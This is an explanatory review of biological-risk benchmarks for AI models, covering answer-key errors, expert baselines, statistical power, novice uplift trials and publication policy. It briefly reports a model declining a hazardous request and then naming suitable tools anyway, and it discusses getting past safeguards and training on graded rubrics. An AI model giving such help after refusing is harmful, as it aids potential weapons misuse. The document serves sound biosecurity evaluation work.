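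Some questions have more than one defensible answer. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), which examined 99 of the exam's physics questions and found 16 with wrong or physically impossible answers, gives an example from materials science. The answer key uses a limit of ten million load cycles, but one million is equally standard, so a model that chooses it loses the point. *Bioinfoysis Technical Report* (2026) found similar problems in BixBench, a test of biological data analysis. The stored answer sometimes depended on an unstated choice about which data to include, and for some tasks, rerunning the analysis gave a different answer. Evaluators can rewrite such questions or accept a range of answers.

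Human or automated graders can also make mistakes when the answer key is right. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) had physicists sort disputed answers into benchmark errors, grader errors and model errors. Only model errors are evidence about the model's ability. Grader errors matter for biology tests with written answers, which language models often grade. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to report whether they compared a language-model grader with human graders.

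A full review of a large test is expensive, but the models' own results can show where to look. *BioEVAL* (2026), a bioengineering benchmark, tested 21 models on 380 multiple-choice questions and then sent 40 of the questions back for expert review. These were 20 of the 31 questions that every model answered correctly and the 20 that the fewest models answered correctly. A question that nearly every model fails may be hard or may have a wrong answer key, and one that every model passes does not help to tell models apart. This method can miss errors in questions of medium difficulty. Evaluators who recheck only the failures will tend to raise scores, because they can restore points that models deserved but will not remove points that models got by matching a wrong key.

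Experts checked WMDP and the Virology Capabilities Test before release, but there seems to be no published audit of either answer key on this scale. This makes it hard to say what a model that knew all the material would score on WMDP. Three Amazon models scored between 82% and 84% on the biology questions. They may lack the knowledge to answer the rest, or the answer key may be wrong for some of those questions.

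### How good the expert score is

Evaluators usually compare a model's score with that of experts, and a weak expert baseline makes the model look better. According to Zhang and colleagues, the experts who took SecureBio's multiple-response tests had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except language models and colleagues. A virologist whose experiment failed would normally ask a colleague and might spend days on the problem. The expert baseline of 22% on the Virology Capabilities Test therefore measures what a specialist can do alone in half an hour or less, which may be well below what a laboratory can do.

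Questions outside a person's specialty lower the human score further. Suppose a test covers ten specialties equally, and each expert answers 60% of the questions correctly in their own field and 15% in the others. Experts who take the whole test will average about 20%. A model that scores 40% in every field would have twice the expert score, yet specialists would beat it by 20 percentage points in their own fields. The virology test avoids this problem by asking experts only about their own areas. Even so, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of the virologists, and *RefusalBench* puts other leading models between the 61st and 89th percentiles. Percentiles are useful here because an average doesn't show whether a few experts did much better than the rest.

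A small panel of experts makes the baseline imprecise. If ten experts take a test and their scores typically differ from the average by 15 points, the margin of error on the average is about 11 points either way. An error in the expert baseline changes the date on which models appear to overtake experts, but not the trend from one model to the next.

McCaslin and colleagues developed a reporting standard that covers human baselines, in consultation with 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. Under the standard, a developer should report who the participants were, how it recruited them, how they performed, what encouraged them to do well and how their test differed from the model's. A developer without a human baseline should explain why and offer another comparison. Because the standard covers only reporting, a developer could satisfy it with a poor baseline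 that was fully described, though readers could then at least discount the result.

### How large a difference must be

Because a test contains only a sample of the possible questions, a score *p* on *n* questions has a 95% margin of error of approximately:

- margin = 1.96 × √[*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*]

Meta's published results provide a check. Its model scored 63.6% on WMDP's 1,987 cybersecurity questions with a margin of 2.2 points, and the formula gives 2.1. The margin is largest for scores near 50%, which the following table assumes:

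| Number of questions | Margin for one score | Smallest significant difference between two models | Same, with question-by-question comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.8 points | 13.9 points | 8.8 points |
| 322 | ±5.5 points | 7.7 points | 4.9 points |
| 1,273 | ±2.7 points | 3.9 points | 2.5 points |

The three rows match the sizes of the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, the original Virology Capabilities Test and WMDP's biology section. The third column is calculated as if the two scores were independent. But both models answer the same questions, so an evaluator with the individual results can ignore the questions that both get right or both get wrong. The last column is calculated for this comparison, assuming that only one model is right on a fifth of the questions. The comparison can detect much smaller changes without further testing, but outsiders can't make it from the overall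 percentages that companies usually publish.

A true improvement of exactly the size in the third column would be statistically significant only about half the time. To be detected four times out of five, a true improvement would have to be about 20 points on a benchmark of 100 questions, 11 points on one of 322 and 5.5 points on one of 1,273.

Running the same test repeatedly averages out the variation in a model's answers, but it doesn't reduce the sampling error that comes from having a limited number of questions. Meta cautions that its error margins for chemical and biological tests combine these two sources of uncertainty. Adding questions reduces the sampling error, but it doesn't correct errors caused by wrong answer keys, shortcuts or refusals.

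Some of the score differences in *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* are clear, and others are doubtful. On the virology test, Nova 2.0 Lite scored 29%, Nova 1.0 Pro 15% and Nova Premier 30%. If all three took the full set of 322 questions, the 14-point gain over Nova 1.0 Pro is much too large to be chance, but the one-point gap with Premier could easily be chance. On ProtocolQA, which has 108 questions, Nova 2.0 Lite scored 49% and Nova 1.0 Pro 34%. That 15-point gain barely exceeds the 13 points needed for significance, and Amazon reported the best of three settings for the newer model.

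The formula also assumes that the questions are independent. Amazon's largest practical test, BioLP-Bench, has 800 questions but covers only 11 laboratory protocols. Nova 2.0 Lite scored 24% on it and Nova 1.0 Pro scored 11%, a difference that chance would be very unlikely to explain if the 800 questions were unrelated. But if a model that understands a protocol tends to get most of the questions about it right, the test provides closer to 11 independent results than 800, and the true margin of error is much wider than the formula gives.

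## Do benchmark scores predict what people can do with AI help?

If benchmark scores predicted uplift, people would gain most from AI on the tests where models do best, and would gain more each time a new model scored higher. Testing this requires experiments with people. Anthropic measured more uplift with each of three successive models in its acquisition trial, but the groups were very small. Most other researchers have run a single trial with the models available at the time.

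The earliest trials found little uplift from language models. In a 2024 RAND study, summarised by Gupta and colleagues, 15 teams role-played planning a biological attack, some with the internet alone and some with a language model as well. Their plans did not differ significantly in viability (p = 0.64). Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about two times in three. The models dated from the summer of 2023, so the result has little bearing on current ones. OpenAI then tested 50 experts and 50 students and found at most mild uplift, which was not significant after a correction for multiple comparisons.

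### Novices on benchmark questions

Zhang and colleagues made the most direct comparison, because people and models attempted the same benchmark tasks. Their 57 novices had up to 13 hours for the longest task, and those with models did better than those without on seven of the eight sets. The overall odds ratio was 4.16 (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Results varied widely by test. A dash marks a score missing from the paper's text.

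| Test | Novices without models | Novices with models | Models alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | – |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 41.1% on average |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | – | 25.3% | 49.2% |
| LAB-Bench | – | 42.2% | 60.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | – | 27.8% | 10.7% on average, 21.1% at best |
| ABC-Bench, fragment design | 16.7% | 77.8% | – |
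| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% | – |

A model's benchmark score is a poor guide to how much of its ability a novice will use, even when the task is the benchmark's own questions. A novice could have earned roughly the model's own score by copying each question into it and submitting the answer. Novices did about as well as the average model on the pathogen test, but on the molecular biology test they got half the models' score and did worse than the experts, who averaged 32.5%.

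Part of the loss may come from people trusting the models too little. Participants who deferred more to the models tended to score higher, but 83% of those with models tried to check the answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when they compared answers from different models. They also judged their own work poorly, and were right only about 45% of the time when they reported complete confidence in an answer.

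Safeguards probably explain little of the loss, since about 90% of participants with models gave no sign of difficulty getting past them. The paper's abstract describes these participants as reporting little difficulty, which is a stronger claim than that they didn't complain.

On Humanity's Last Exam, the novices beat even the best model, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that people add particular value on open-ended questions. This evidence is very weak because the study used only 18 questions from the exam. The novices' score of 27.8% corresponds to five correct answers, and the best model's 21.1% to about four. Some participants had also found the exam's questions online.

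The other question sets have a similar weakness, because the same ten people answered all of them. Some of the study's participants had experience evaluating language models or writing prompts for them, so they may have used the models better than most beginners would. The claim that novices outperformed experts also needs a caveat, because novices had up to 90 minutes for each question on the virology and pathogen tests, while experts had 15 to 30.

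Other participants, with scientific backgrounds and programming experience, did the coding tasks. The large gain on fragment design is based on about 15 of them. The paper does not give the number of successes, but the two scores match seven out of nine and one out of six.

The only set without a gain was Long-Form Virology, a series of six design tasks. Zhang and colleagues gave every participant the main scientific paper on the method, so the control group did not have to find it. They think this is why the models made no difference, which is plausible, because a model that mostly saves people a search is little help to someone who already has the right document. But they also accidentally left out a required part of the instructions, and some models refused to help, so the result is weak evidence either way.

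### Plans on paper

An attacker would have to combine many answers. In a study published in July 2026, Gupta and colleagues tested people's ability to do this by asking them to write whole plans. Gupta and four co-authors work at Amazon, and most of the others work at Nemesys Insights. The 527 participants generally needed at least one college course in a relevant subject but could not have a degree in it. The nuclear scenario had no minimum coursework requirement.

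The researchers divided participants in each domain into three groups:

- The crossover group spent six hours planning with a search engine, then four hours on a second day revising the plan with a model.
- The control group planned with a search engine on the first day only.
- The treatment group planned with the model on the first day only.

This design gives two measures of uplift. Generative uplift is the difference between plans written with the model from the start and all first-day plans written without it. Revisionist uplift is the improvement in the crossover group's plans from the first day to the second.

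The second measure, revisionist uplift, has a serious flaw because nobody revised a plan without the model for comparison. People given four more hours would probably improve their plans anyway, so the measure includes the effect of extra time. This makes it hard to interpret the chemical result, in which the model improved the operational side of existing plans but not the science.

Experts rated each stage without knowing which plans involved the model. Technical experts judged its accuracy, completeness and chance of success. Operational experts, with backgrounds in fields such as terrorism research or law enforcement, judged whether the attacker would carry it out without being caught. To count as material uplift, an improvement on at least one of these ratings had to be statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons, and at least a tenth of the scale, for both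 generative and revisionist uplift.

Gupta and colleagues report that only the radiological domain met this standard, but their written results do not establish that it did. They describe significant generative uplift on technical ratings in that domain but mention no matching revisionist uplift, and their recommendations for follow-up work refer only to generative uplift.

Technical experts gave radiological plans written with the model from the start an average 28% chance of delivering the weapon, compared with 17% for plans that people had revised with it. This gap raises further doubt about whether the revised plans met the study's definition of material uplift, although they may still have improved enough over their first versions to do so. If they did not, the study found a real effect on plans written with the model from the start, but the overall result fell short of its definition.

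A separate criterion tested whether the plans were reliable enough to be dangerous. The researchers set its cut-offs from records of past plots. The cut-off for delivery was 7% for radiological plans, because 3 of 42 past radiological plots had reached the point of use, and 55% for chemical plans, because 214 of 387 had. The radiological plans passed with 23% and the chemical plans failed with 11%, although 11% would have met the radiological cut-off. The criterion has no control group, so an equally good plan written without AI would also pass.

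The study's totals do not quite agree. The conclusion refers to 67 experts, but the methods section lists 46 technical and 32 operational experts, or 78. The difference of 11 equals the number of nuclear experts, who were largely the same people as the radiological experts, so the methods section may count them twice. The group sizes also add up to 531, not 527. Neither discrepancy is large enough to change the main findings.

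Experts rated the model's instruction as equal to a specialist teacher's in 69% of chemical cases and 68% of radiological ones, but only the participants' radiological plans showed technical uplift. Good instruction is much closer to actual help than a multiple-choice score is, yet in this study it did not predict which participants would write better plans.

Amazon's evaluation of Nova 2.0 Lite reports the same pattern of uplift and may describe the same study. The model scored 29% on the Virology Capabilities Test, above the expert average of 22%, but did not materially improve biological plans. A developer who took a score above the expert average as a sign of uplift would have been wrong here, at least about planning.

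Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the experts could only estimate whether they would work. They also rated each stage as if the earlier ones had succeeded. This is a sensible way to find out where a model helps, but good ratings on several stages do not mean that a novice could complete them in sequence.

### Beginners in the laboratory

Harmless laboratory tasks come closer to testing what people can do with AI help. In December 2025 Romero-Severson and colleagues published a pilot study, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*. Ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory with no laboratory experience spent three days on a routine procedure with bacteria. Five could use only the internet, and the other five could also use an OpenAI model. Gupta and colleagues describe the result as a trend in favour of the AI group, but say the study was too small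 to settle the matter.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial by the non-profit Active Site. The 153 participants had minimal laboratory experience and worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The five tasks together modelled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence: handling small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA (molecular cloning), producing a virus and measuring RNA.

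The researchers gave participants objectives but no instructions, and participants had to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. Half could use the internet, with language models blocked. The other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety filters that normally block dangerous conversations. The researchers had chosen these models partly for their scores on relevant biology benchmarks, so the trial in effect tested whether high-scoring models help beginners in the lab.

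The main measure was whether people completed all three core tasks (cell growth, cloning and virus production). Four of the 77 people with models did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The clearest sign of a benefit was in cell growth, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without. The p-value for that difference was 0.059 on a one-sided test, which checks only for an improvement, so a two-sided test would have given weaker evidence.

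Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% of those with access to a model grew cells successfully, compared with 62.5% of those without, a statistically significant difference. This comparison is less reliable because it leaves out people who stopped coming, and access to a model may have affected who stayed.

After seeing how few people finished, Hong and colleagues decided to combine results from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62, which ranges from a moderate disadvantage to a large gain. Multiplying this figure across the steps of the workflow would overstate the effect, since the same model gives a ratio of only 1.32 for the whole core sequence.

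People with models also got further into the tasks. The researchers tracked 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group completed each one except the final step of cloning. This is weaker evidence than 22 independent comparisons would be, because someone who starts a task early and keeps going is counted at every later step as well.

### What a trial of this size can detect

The core result is often read as evidence that models did not help, but the trial was too small to rule out a doubling. The chance that a trial detects a real difference is its power. If *c* is the control group's success rate, *a* is the AI group's rate and *n* is the number of people in each group, the usual normal approximation gives:

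- standard error = √{[*a*(1 − *a*) + *c*(1 − *c*)] / *n*}
- power ≈ Φ[(*a* − *c*) / standard error − 1.96]

Suppose AI doubled the success rate from 6% to 12%, with 76 people in each group. The standard error would be about 4.6 percentage points, so the true difference of 6 points would be 1.3 standard errors. The power would be Φ(−0.66), where Φ is the share of a standard normal distribution below a given value. That is about 25%, so a trial like this would miss the doubling about three times out of four.

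The one-sided test that Hong and colleagues used would raise the power to about 36% on the same approximation. A trial would need about 350 people in each group to reach 80% power with a two-sided test. With 76 in each group, it could reliably detect a rise from 6% only if the rate reached about 21% or more.

Statistical power depends heavily on the difficulty of the task. On the cell task, where 55% of the control group succeeded, the same trial could reliably detect a rise to about 76%, a ratio of only 1.4. A trial with tasks that about half the control group can do will detect much smaller relative gains than one with harder tasks, but the easier tasks may lack the step that stops most would-be attackers.

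Active Site says in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that it deliberately made the conditions very challenging, and it takes the result as some assurance that there was no large effect. This fairly cautious conclusion is reasonable for the models of mid-2025. The trial is good evidence that models that outscored experts on benchmarks did not turn beginners into competent virologists, but it is poor evidence about whether those models produced a smaller gain.

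### Where participants went wrong

Conversation records from the trial suggest some participants failed because the models gave them bad advice. Hong and colleagues found that models often produced incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials for cloning. Participants with access to models submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but were no more likely to request the right ones. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, told Hindustan Times that models would quickly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong.

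In a follow-up analysis, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), Rodriguez, Mak and Admans of SecureBio and RAND looked closely at the cloning task. Before doing any practical work, participants had to choose the right DNA fragments from a supplied set and a suitable method for joining them. This part needed only a computer, so a model should have been able to help with it.

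The original trial had counted 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials as choosing correctly. Since only 12 of them went on to produce the right DNA, most of the failures seemed to come from practical work. But many had requested several fragments, only some of them right. When Rodriguez and colleagues checked the laboratory notebooks to see what each person had used in their last attempt, the picture changed:

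| Outcome of the cloning task | People in the AI group |
|---|---|
| Never requested materials | 17 |
| Used the wrong fragments | 27 |
| Used the right fragments but the wrong method | 4 |
| Had a workable design but failed | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Only 29 people had a design that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. Under the original count, the success rate for the practical stage would have been 21%. Of the 48 people who requested materials and failed, 31 had a faulty design, so laboratory skill could not have made their last attempt succeed.

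The 41% success rate probably overestimates how well the people without a workable design would have done with one. Those who reached a workable design may have been more careful or more able in general, and Rodriguez and colleagues accept that the rest might have failed in the lab anyway. If all 60 had started with a workable design and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have produced the right DNA instead of 12. That is a rough upper estimate for one task, and those 25 would still have had to produce the virus.

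The recount also covers only people who had models. Without the same check on the internet group's notebooks, it can't show whether people with models made more design errors than they would have by searching the web. However, many of the failures in the recount were of a kind that a computer-based test could detect.

Existing tests did not necessarily predict these failures. In Zhang and colleagues' study, participants with models from the same period scored 77.8% on ABC-Bench's fragment-design task, which sounds similar to the step that many people failed in the laboratory. The two studies had different participants, and the laboratory task asked people to choose fragments from a set rather than design them. Still, the contrast shows that it is risky to infer success on one task from a high score on another with a similar name.

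Newer models seem to give better advice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the serious mistakes they found, and that the 2025 models were much worse at handling poorly written prompts. The researchers expect future trials to find more uplift. This is a reasonable prediction, but better advice only helps people who ask for it, recognise it and can carry it out.

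### The dispute over tacit knowledge

The benefit of better advice depends partly on how much a lack of tacit knowledge holds beginners back. The term covers both physical skill, such as handling cells without contaminating them, and judgement, such as working out which of several possible faults ruined an experiment. People in this debate do not always say which they mean.

Michael Imperiale, an emeritus professor of microbiology at the University of Michigan, told Hindustan Times that unleashing a deadly agent takes more than putting DNA or RNA into cells. The newspaper adds that working out why a delicate experiment failed, and how to fix it, is an essential skill that nobody can learn from a textbook alone. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), a newer benchmark that tests reasoning about real laboratory procedures, gives this view some support. It reports that models do comparatively well at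 drawing conclusions from experimental evidence. They do worse when a task depends on an expert's sense of which approach is most likely or best, though this finding comes from an informal look at the failures.

The trial also offers evidence of a barrier. Seventeen people had a workable cloning design and still failed. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, which suggests they needed to see techniques as well as read about them. Over the eight weeks, people with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while people without them became more convinced that a model would have helped.

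However, the results for individual tasks do not suggest that tacit knowledge is a strict barrier to AI help. The models seemed to help most with growing cells, which depends heavily on careful handling. In cloning, which has a large computational part, the AI group did slightly worse than the control group. Active Site concludes that models showed signs of helping with tasks that involve tacit knowledge. One explanation is that growing cells is a routine procedure for which a model can give reliable step-by-step instructions, while cloning required an answer specific to the materials supplied.

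A laboratory robot can also replace much of the manual skill, at least for one well-documented procedure. In Liu and colleagues' successful experiments with such a robot, the model corrected its coding errors in a single attempt once it had seen the error message. But the robot is expensive and needs someone to run it, and a beginner working alone is unlikely to have the robot or an operator.

Expertise may also affect how much AI helps. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with basic university training in biology could gain more than complete novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Hong and colleagues found no sign that earlier experience with biology or with language models changed how much AI helped, but they could check this only for the task of growing cells, and a trial of this size would easily miss such a difference.

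On balance, the cloning records support a position between the two sides. Bad advice accounted for more of the observed failures than poor technique did, so it is hard to argue that a lack of tacit knowledge alone held people back. But more than half of those with a workable design still failed, and a better model would not necessarily have prevented those failures. As models improve, poor technique could account for a growing share of failures, even if the total number falls.

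### Newer models and the next trials

As of November 2026, nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models. The human evidence on those models comes from written work, such as Anthropic's virology trial of Claude Mythos Preview and Reflection's small trial of Beam. These studies can't show whether the newer models, which score better on benchmarks, have changed what novices achieve in the lab.

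Laboratory trials are slow. The participants in Active Site's trial worked from June to August 2025, the results came out the following February, and the analysis of the cloning records took until November. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports that the trial needed four people's full attention for over a year. Luca Righetti, a METR researcher, was a senior author of the trial.

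Cost is less of an obstacle to running a trial than one might expect. METR puts the trial at $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for creating the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. Reusing a benchmark is still far cheaper than running another trial. At the same cost per person, a trial with 350 people in each group would cost nearly $9 million, though the true figure would probably be lower because some costs would not grow with the number of participants.

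Better benchmarks could narrow the gap between trials. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) tests models on planning the kind of work that went wrong in the trial, but gives each model a fixed request and one chance to answer. The paper notes that scientists usually ask follow-up questions and revise a plan as results come in, and that the benchmark doesn't measure whether a model improves laboratory results. It suggests longer exchanges and real experiments based on the models' designs.

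The trial's records could help with the first of these. Researchers could build a test from the questions beginners asked, including the vague and mistaken ones, to measure whether a model can help someone who doesn't know what to ask. They could run it on each new model and compare the advice with what participants received in 2025. The test would have caught many of the errors behind the 31 faulty cloning designs, but it could not show whether the 17 people who failed with a workable design would have done better.

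## What can safely be published

Anyone who built a benchmark from the trial's records would have to decide how much of it to publish. A benchmark has questions, answers and a scoring method, and running it adds the models' responses and scores. These parts differ in how much they would help an attacker and in what an outside reviewer needs them for.

| Part of the benchmark | What an attacker could gain | What a reviewer loses if it is secret |
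|---|---|---|
| Questions | A list of the problems that specialists think matter | The means to judge whether the test is relevant and hard |
| Answers | Solutions that experts have checked | The means to find mistakes in the answer key |
| Grading rubrics | A checklist of what a complete answer contains | The means to tell what a partial score represents |
| Model transcripts | The model's advice, and sometimes wording that weakened its safeguards | Evidence of how the model went wrong and how well evaluators prompted it |
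| Scores by topic | A guide to which model helps with which step | Evidence of which obstacles a model removes |
| Total scores | A rough ranking of models | The trend from one model to the next |

Answers and rubrics are usually the most dangerous parts of a benchmark, but a list of tasks can be hazardous without any answers. Ackerman and colleagues published the nine categories and 27 elements of their framework for bacterial threats, which they considered too general to add anything to the existing literature. They restricted the ordered list of 117 tasks to vetted users because an attacker could use it as a blueprint. Beginners often don't know what to ask, and a complete list in the right order would largely solve that problem. But a reviewer without the list can't check whether it omits an important step.

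A detailed rubric is close to a model answer. SecureBio's World Class Bio is a set of 96 open-ended questions on biology that only a handful of experts know. SecureBio grades each answer against a list of points that the answer must or must not contain. Publishing those points would give away much of the knowledge. Without them, a reader can't tell whether an answer with half the points is half of a working solution or a nearly complete one with a fatal gap. SecureBio could, at little risk, reveal how many points a typical question has and how it weights them.

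Evaluators can often redact transcripts without making them useless. SecureBio's report on a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 quotes an answer in which the model declined a request and then named suitable tools anyway. The report replaces the purpose of the request and the names of the tools with bracketed descriptions. Readers can see what kind of failure occurred without learning the question or the answer, though they have to trust SecureBio's judgement that the tools were suitable.

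### Rankings and training data

Total scores reveal no scientific details, but they can show an attacker which model would be most useful. Although reviewers need refusal rates to interpret the scores, publishing both adds to this risk by showing which capable models are least likely to refuse. A developer can respond by strengthening the safeguards on a hosted model, but not on copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

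Some evaluators deal with this by not naming the model, as Ackerman's team did in its pilot because the model refused so few prompts. Ho and Berg mention two other outside evaluations that did not identify the models. Anonymity makes a result useless as a baseline, because nobody can rerun the model or compare it with its successors. It also seems to offer little protection, since rankings of general ability are already public and an attacker can easily try several models. Total scores for named models therefore seem worth publishing in most cases, though an unusually capable open-weight model with weak safeguards might justify an exception.

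The other risk is that someone could use a graded question set to train a model in the dangerous ability the set was meant to detect. The model can learn by imitating correct answers, though a few hundred examples would teach it only a limited amount. A rubric, however, can be used repeatedly. The model attempts a question many times, an automated grader scores each attempt, and training reinforces whatever scored well.

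Biological data raises similar concerns. Some developers have chosen not to train their models on virology data, according to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), but if the data remains on the web, other people can use it to give those models the missing ability. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) proposes sorting new pathogen data into tiers of risk and controlling access only to a narrow, especially worrying subset. The same approach would suit benchmarks, since most of what a developer could report about a test is far less useful for training than its answers and rubrics.

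WMDP's makers publish its questions but require researchers to apply for the collection of biology papers used to test whether a model can "unlearn" hazardous knowledge. The same papers could be used to teach a model that knowledge. Applicants list their names, affiliations and collaborators on a form from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) and SecureBio, *Access to CAIS & SecureBio WMDP-Bio Unlearning Forget Corpora*, and may not pass the papers on. They can enter "N/A" as an affiliation and are told to send an email if the papers have not arrived within 24 hours. This suggests fairly light vetting, which may be reasonable for a collection of papers but would be too little for an answer key on weapons.

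### Publishing proxy questions

WMDP's questions are public because its makers tried to keep hazardous knowledge out of them. They chose questions about safer, related knowledge, had experts check them, and filtered the set for sensitive information before releasing it. Anyone can therefore run, criticise and repeat the test, which is how other researchers discovered that models could answer many of its questions from the answer options alone.

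The drawback is that proxy questions measure the hazard less well the further they are from it. In the following example, with invented numbers, one model in five has a dangerous ability. A direct test and a proxy test both catch 90% of the dangerous models, but the proxy test also gives high scores to many harmless ones because its questions cover ordinary science.

| | Proxy test | Direct test |
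|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models that score high | 90% | 90% |
| Harmless models that score high | 60% | 10% |
| Chance that a high-scoring model is dangerous | 27% | 69% |
| Chance that a low-scoring model is dangerous | 6% | 3% |

A low score is reassuring on either test. A high score on the direct test means the model is probably dangerous, but a high score on the proxy test barely raises that probability above the initial 20%. A proxy test can therefore still work as a first screen, but it stops being useful once nearly every new model scores high, as they now do on WMDP's biology questions.

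### Restricting who sees the test

SecureBio restricts access to the Virology Capabilities Test. The test covers laboratory methods that have both harmless and harmful uses, and excludes overtly hazardous material. The *Beam Model Technical Report* therefore cautions that the test measures relevant virology knowledge, not the ability to carry out biological misuse from start to finish. A restricted test can still cover more dangerous subjects than a public one. For example, SecureBio's Human Pathogen Capabilities Test concentrates on pathogens that experts selected for their potential use in weapons.

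The exact terms of access to the virology test are unclear. In its principles for assessing models, SecureBio distinguishes between tests it keeps private, shares with collaborators or makes public, but does not place this test in any of these groups. Developers can evidently run it. Meta reports results on a text-only subset of 101 questions, and Reflection used part of a later edition. OpenAI and Google DeepMind used an early variant with slightly different questions in spring 2025. Outsiders who can't see the questions can't work out how much these differences affect the scores.

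For the tests that it holds privately, SecureBio describes several layers of protection:

- It runs the test for the developer and does not share solutions or scoring information.
- It reports only overall statistics, so that a developer can't identify particular tasks and train the model to do better on them.
- It forbids developers to train on any part of its tests.
- It keeps some tasks from all outsiders and regularly compares models' scores on these with their scores on the rest.
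- It adds canary strings, unique pieces of text that make it easier to detect a leak.

SecureBio says its procedures would prevent harmful misuse even if a company broke its contract. Outsiders can't verify that claim, but withholding the solutions reduces what a company could misuse.

Comparing scores on the two sets of tasks would catch a company that had trained on most of the answers but could easily miss a small leak. Suppose a test has 250 questions that developers may have seen and 50 that no outsider has seen. For a model that scores around 50%, the gap between the two sets would have to be about 15 points to be statistically significant.

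Running a test on the test owner's servers protects the answer key better than it protects the questions. If the developer hosts the model, every question passes through the developer's computers, which could record it. The owner can avoid this by running the model on its own machines, but a company may be unwilling to hand over a valuable unreleased model. If the model is open-weight, the owner can download it and test it in private. For nuclear tests that contain classified information, the law may require private testing of this kind.

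A developer can also keep the whole test secret, as Anthropic did with its 33 questions on biological weapons. Anthropic says they cover specific steps on the way to a weapon. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* objects that readers can't tell whether the model had to recall facts or make a plan, or how much technical detail its answers needed. The paper recommends publishing one example with the hazardous parts removed. A single question would do little to contaminate the test, but would show readers what kind of task the model was scored on.

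The developer chooses which sample to publish and could pick an unusually easy or harmless question. McCaslin and colleagues therefore ask developers to say whether the sample is representative. Their example is an invented question with the pathogen and the technical steps blacked out. In an accompanying note, they place the question in the 54th percentile for difficulty and describe its level of technical detail as typical. An outside expert who had seen the full test could confirm such a note.

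### The STREAM reporting standard

This proposal is part of STREAM, the reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks that McCaslin and colleagues released in August 2025. Its first version has 28 criteria in six groups:

| Group | Criteria | Examples of what a developer should report |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The kind of attacker the test concerns, and a sample question with an answer |
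| Construction and scoring | 9 | The number of questions, the answer format and who wrote the answer key |
| Elicitation | 3 | The model version, the active safeguards and the prompting methods |
| Performance | 3 | Average or maximum scores and their margins of error |
| Baselines | 5 | Who took the test for comparison, and under what conditions |
| Interpretation | 5 | What the results imply about risk, and what would have changed that conclusion |

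Not every criterion applies to every test. For example, a developer that has a human baseline doesn't have to explain why it lacks one. Each applicable criterion earns one point if the report satisfies it, half a point if the report meets only a stated minimum, and nothing otherwise. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it satisfies every applicable criterion. The information must also be in the report itself, so that readers can find the evidence in one place. A developer loses credit for omitting an expert score even if the benchmark's makers have published it elsewhere.

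The group on interpretation goes furthest beyond current practice, but none of it requires a developer to reveal anything about weapons. A developer should say which results would have led it to a different conclusion about risk, and whether it recorded them in advance with a credible outside party. It should predict how much better the model could perform within three to six months as people find better ways to use it, or within 12 to 24 months if the weights will be public. It should also state how long its safety team had to consider the results before release and whether anyone seriously disagreed about them.

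STREAM lets a developer omit details that could help an attacker, without losing points, if it gives them to an independent party such as a government AI institute and includes that party's statement about them in the report. This is most useful for methods of getting past safeguards, because the public needs to know that evaluators tried hard but doesn't need to know what they did. Readers still have to trust the independent party, rather than the company selling the model.

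Because STREAM grades only the reporting, it warns against treating its grade as a sign that a model is safe. It also raises the concern that comparing models only with one another can hide a gradual rise to a worrying level of ability.

### How model reports scored

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, three of the people behind STREAM, used it to assess OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* gives these results for individual tests:

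| Model report | Test | Criteria at least partly met |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | Open-ended ProtocolQA | 11 of 20 |
| o3 | Long-form questions on biological risk | 8 of 22 |
| Claude 4 | Best-reported test, from LAB-Bench | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Best-reported tests, including WMDP | 5 of 19 |

The reports did better collectively than individually. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were at least partly met by one or more reports, including eight that were fully met, so each company could have improved by copying what another already did. No report met the other seven, which included providing sample questions, full details of elicitation and the results that would have changed the company's conclusion. The paper suggests that concern about attackers or commercial secrets could explain the first two omissions, and recommends redaction and outside confirmation as solutions.

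Some omissions had nothing to do with hazards. Google DeepMind's report showed that Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than earlier Gemini models but gave no human scores for comparison. When the three researchers added expert scores, the model was ahead of the experts on three of six tests and plausibly within the margin of error on the rest. Their comparison favors the model on the virology test, because the experts had taken a harder form of it.

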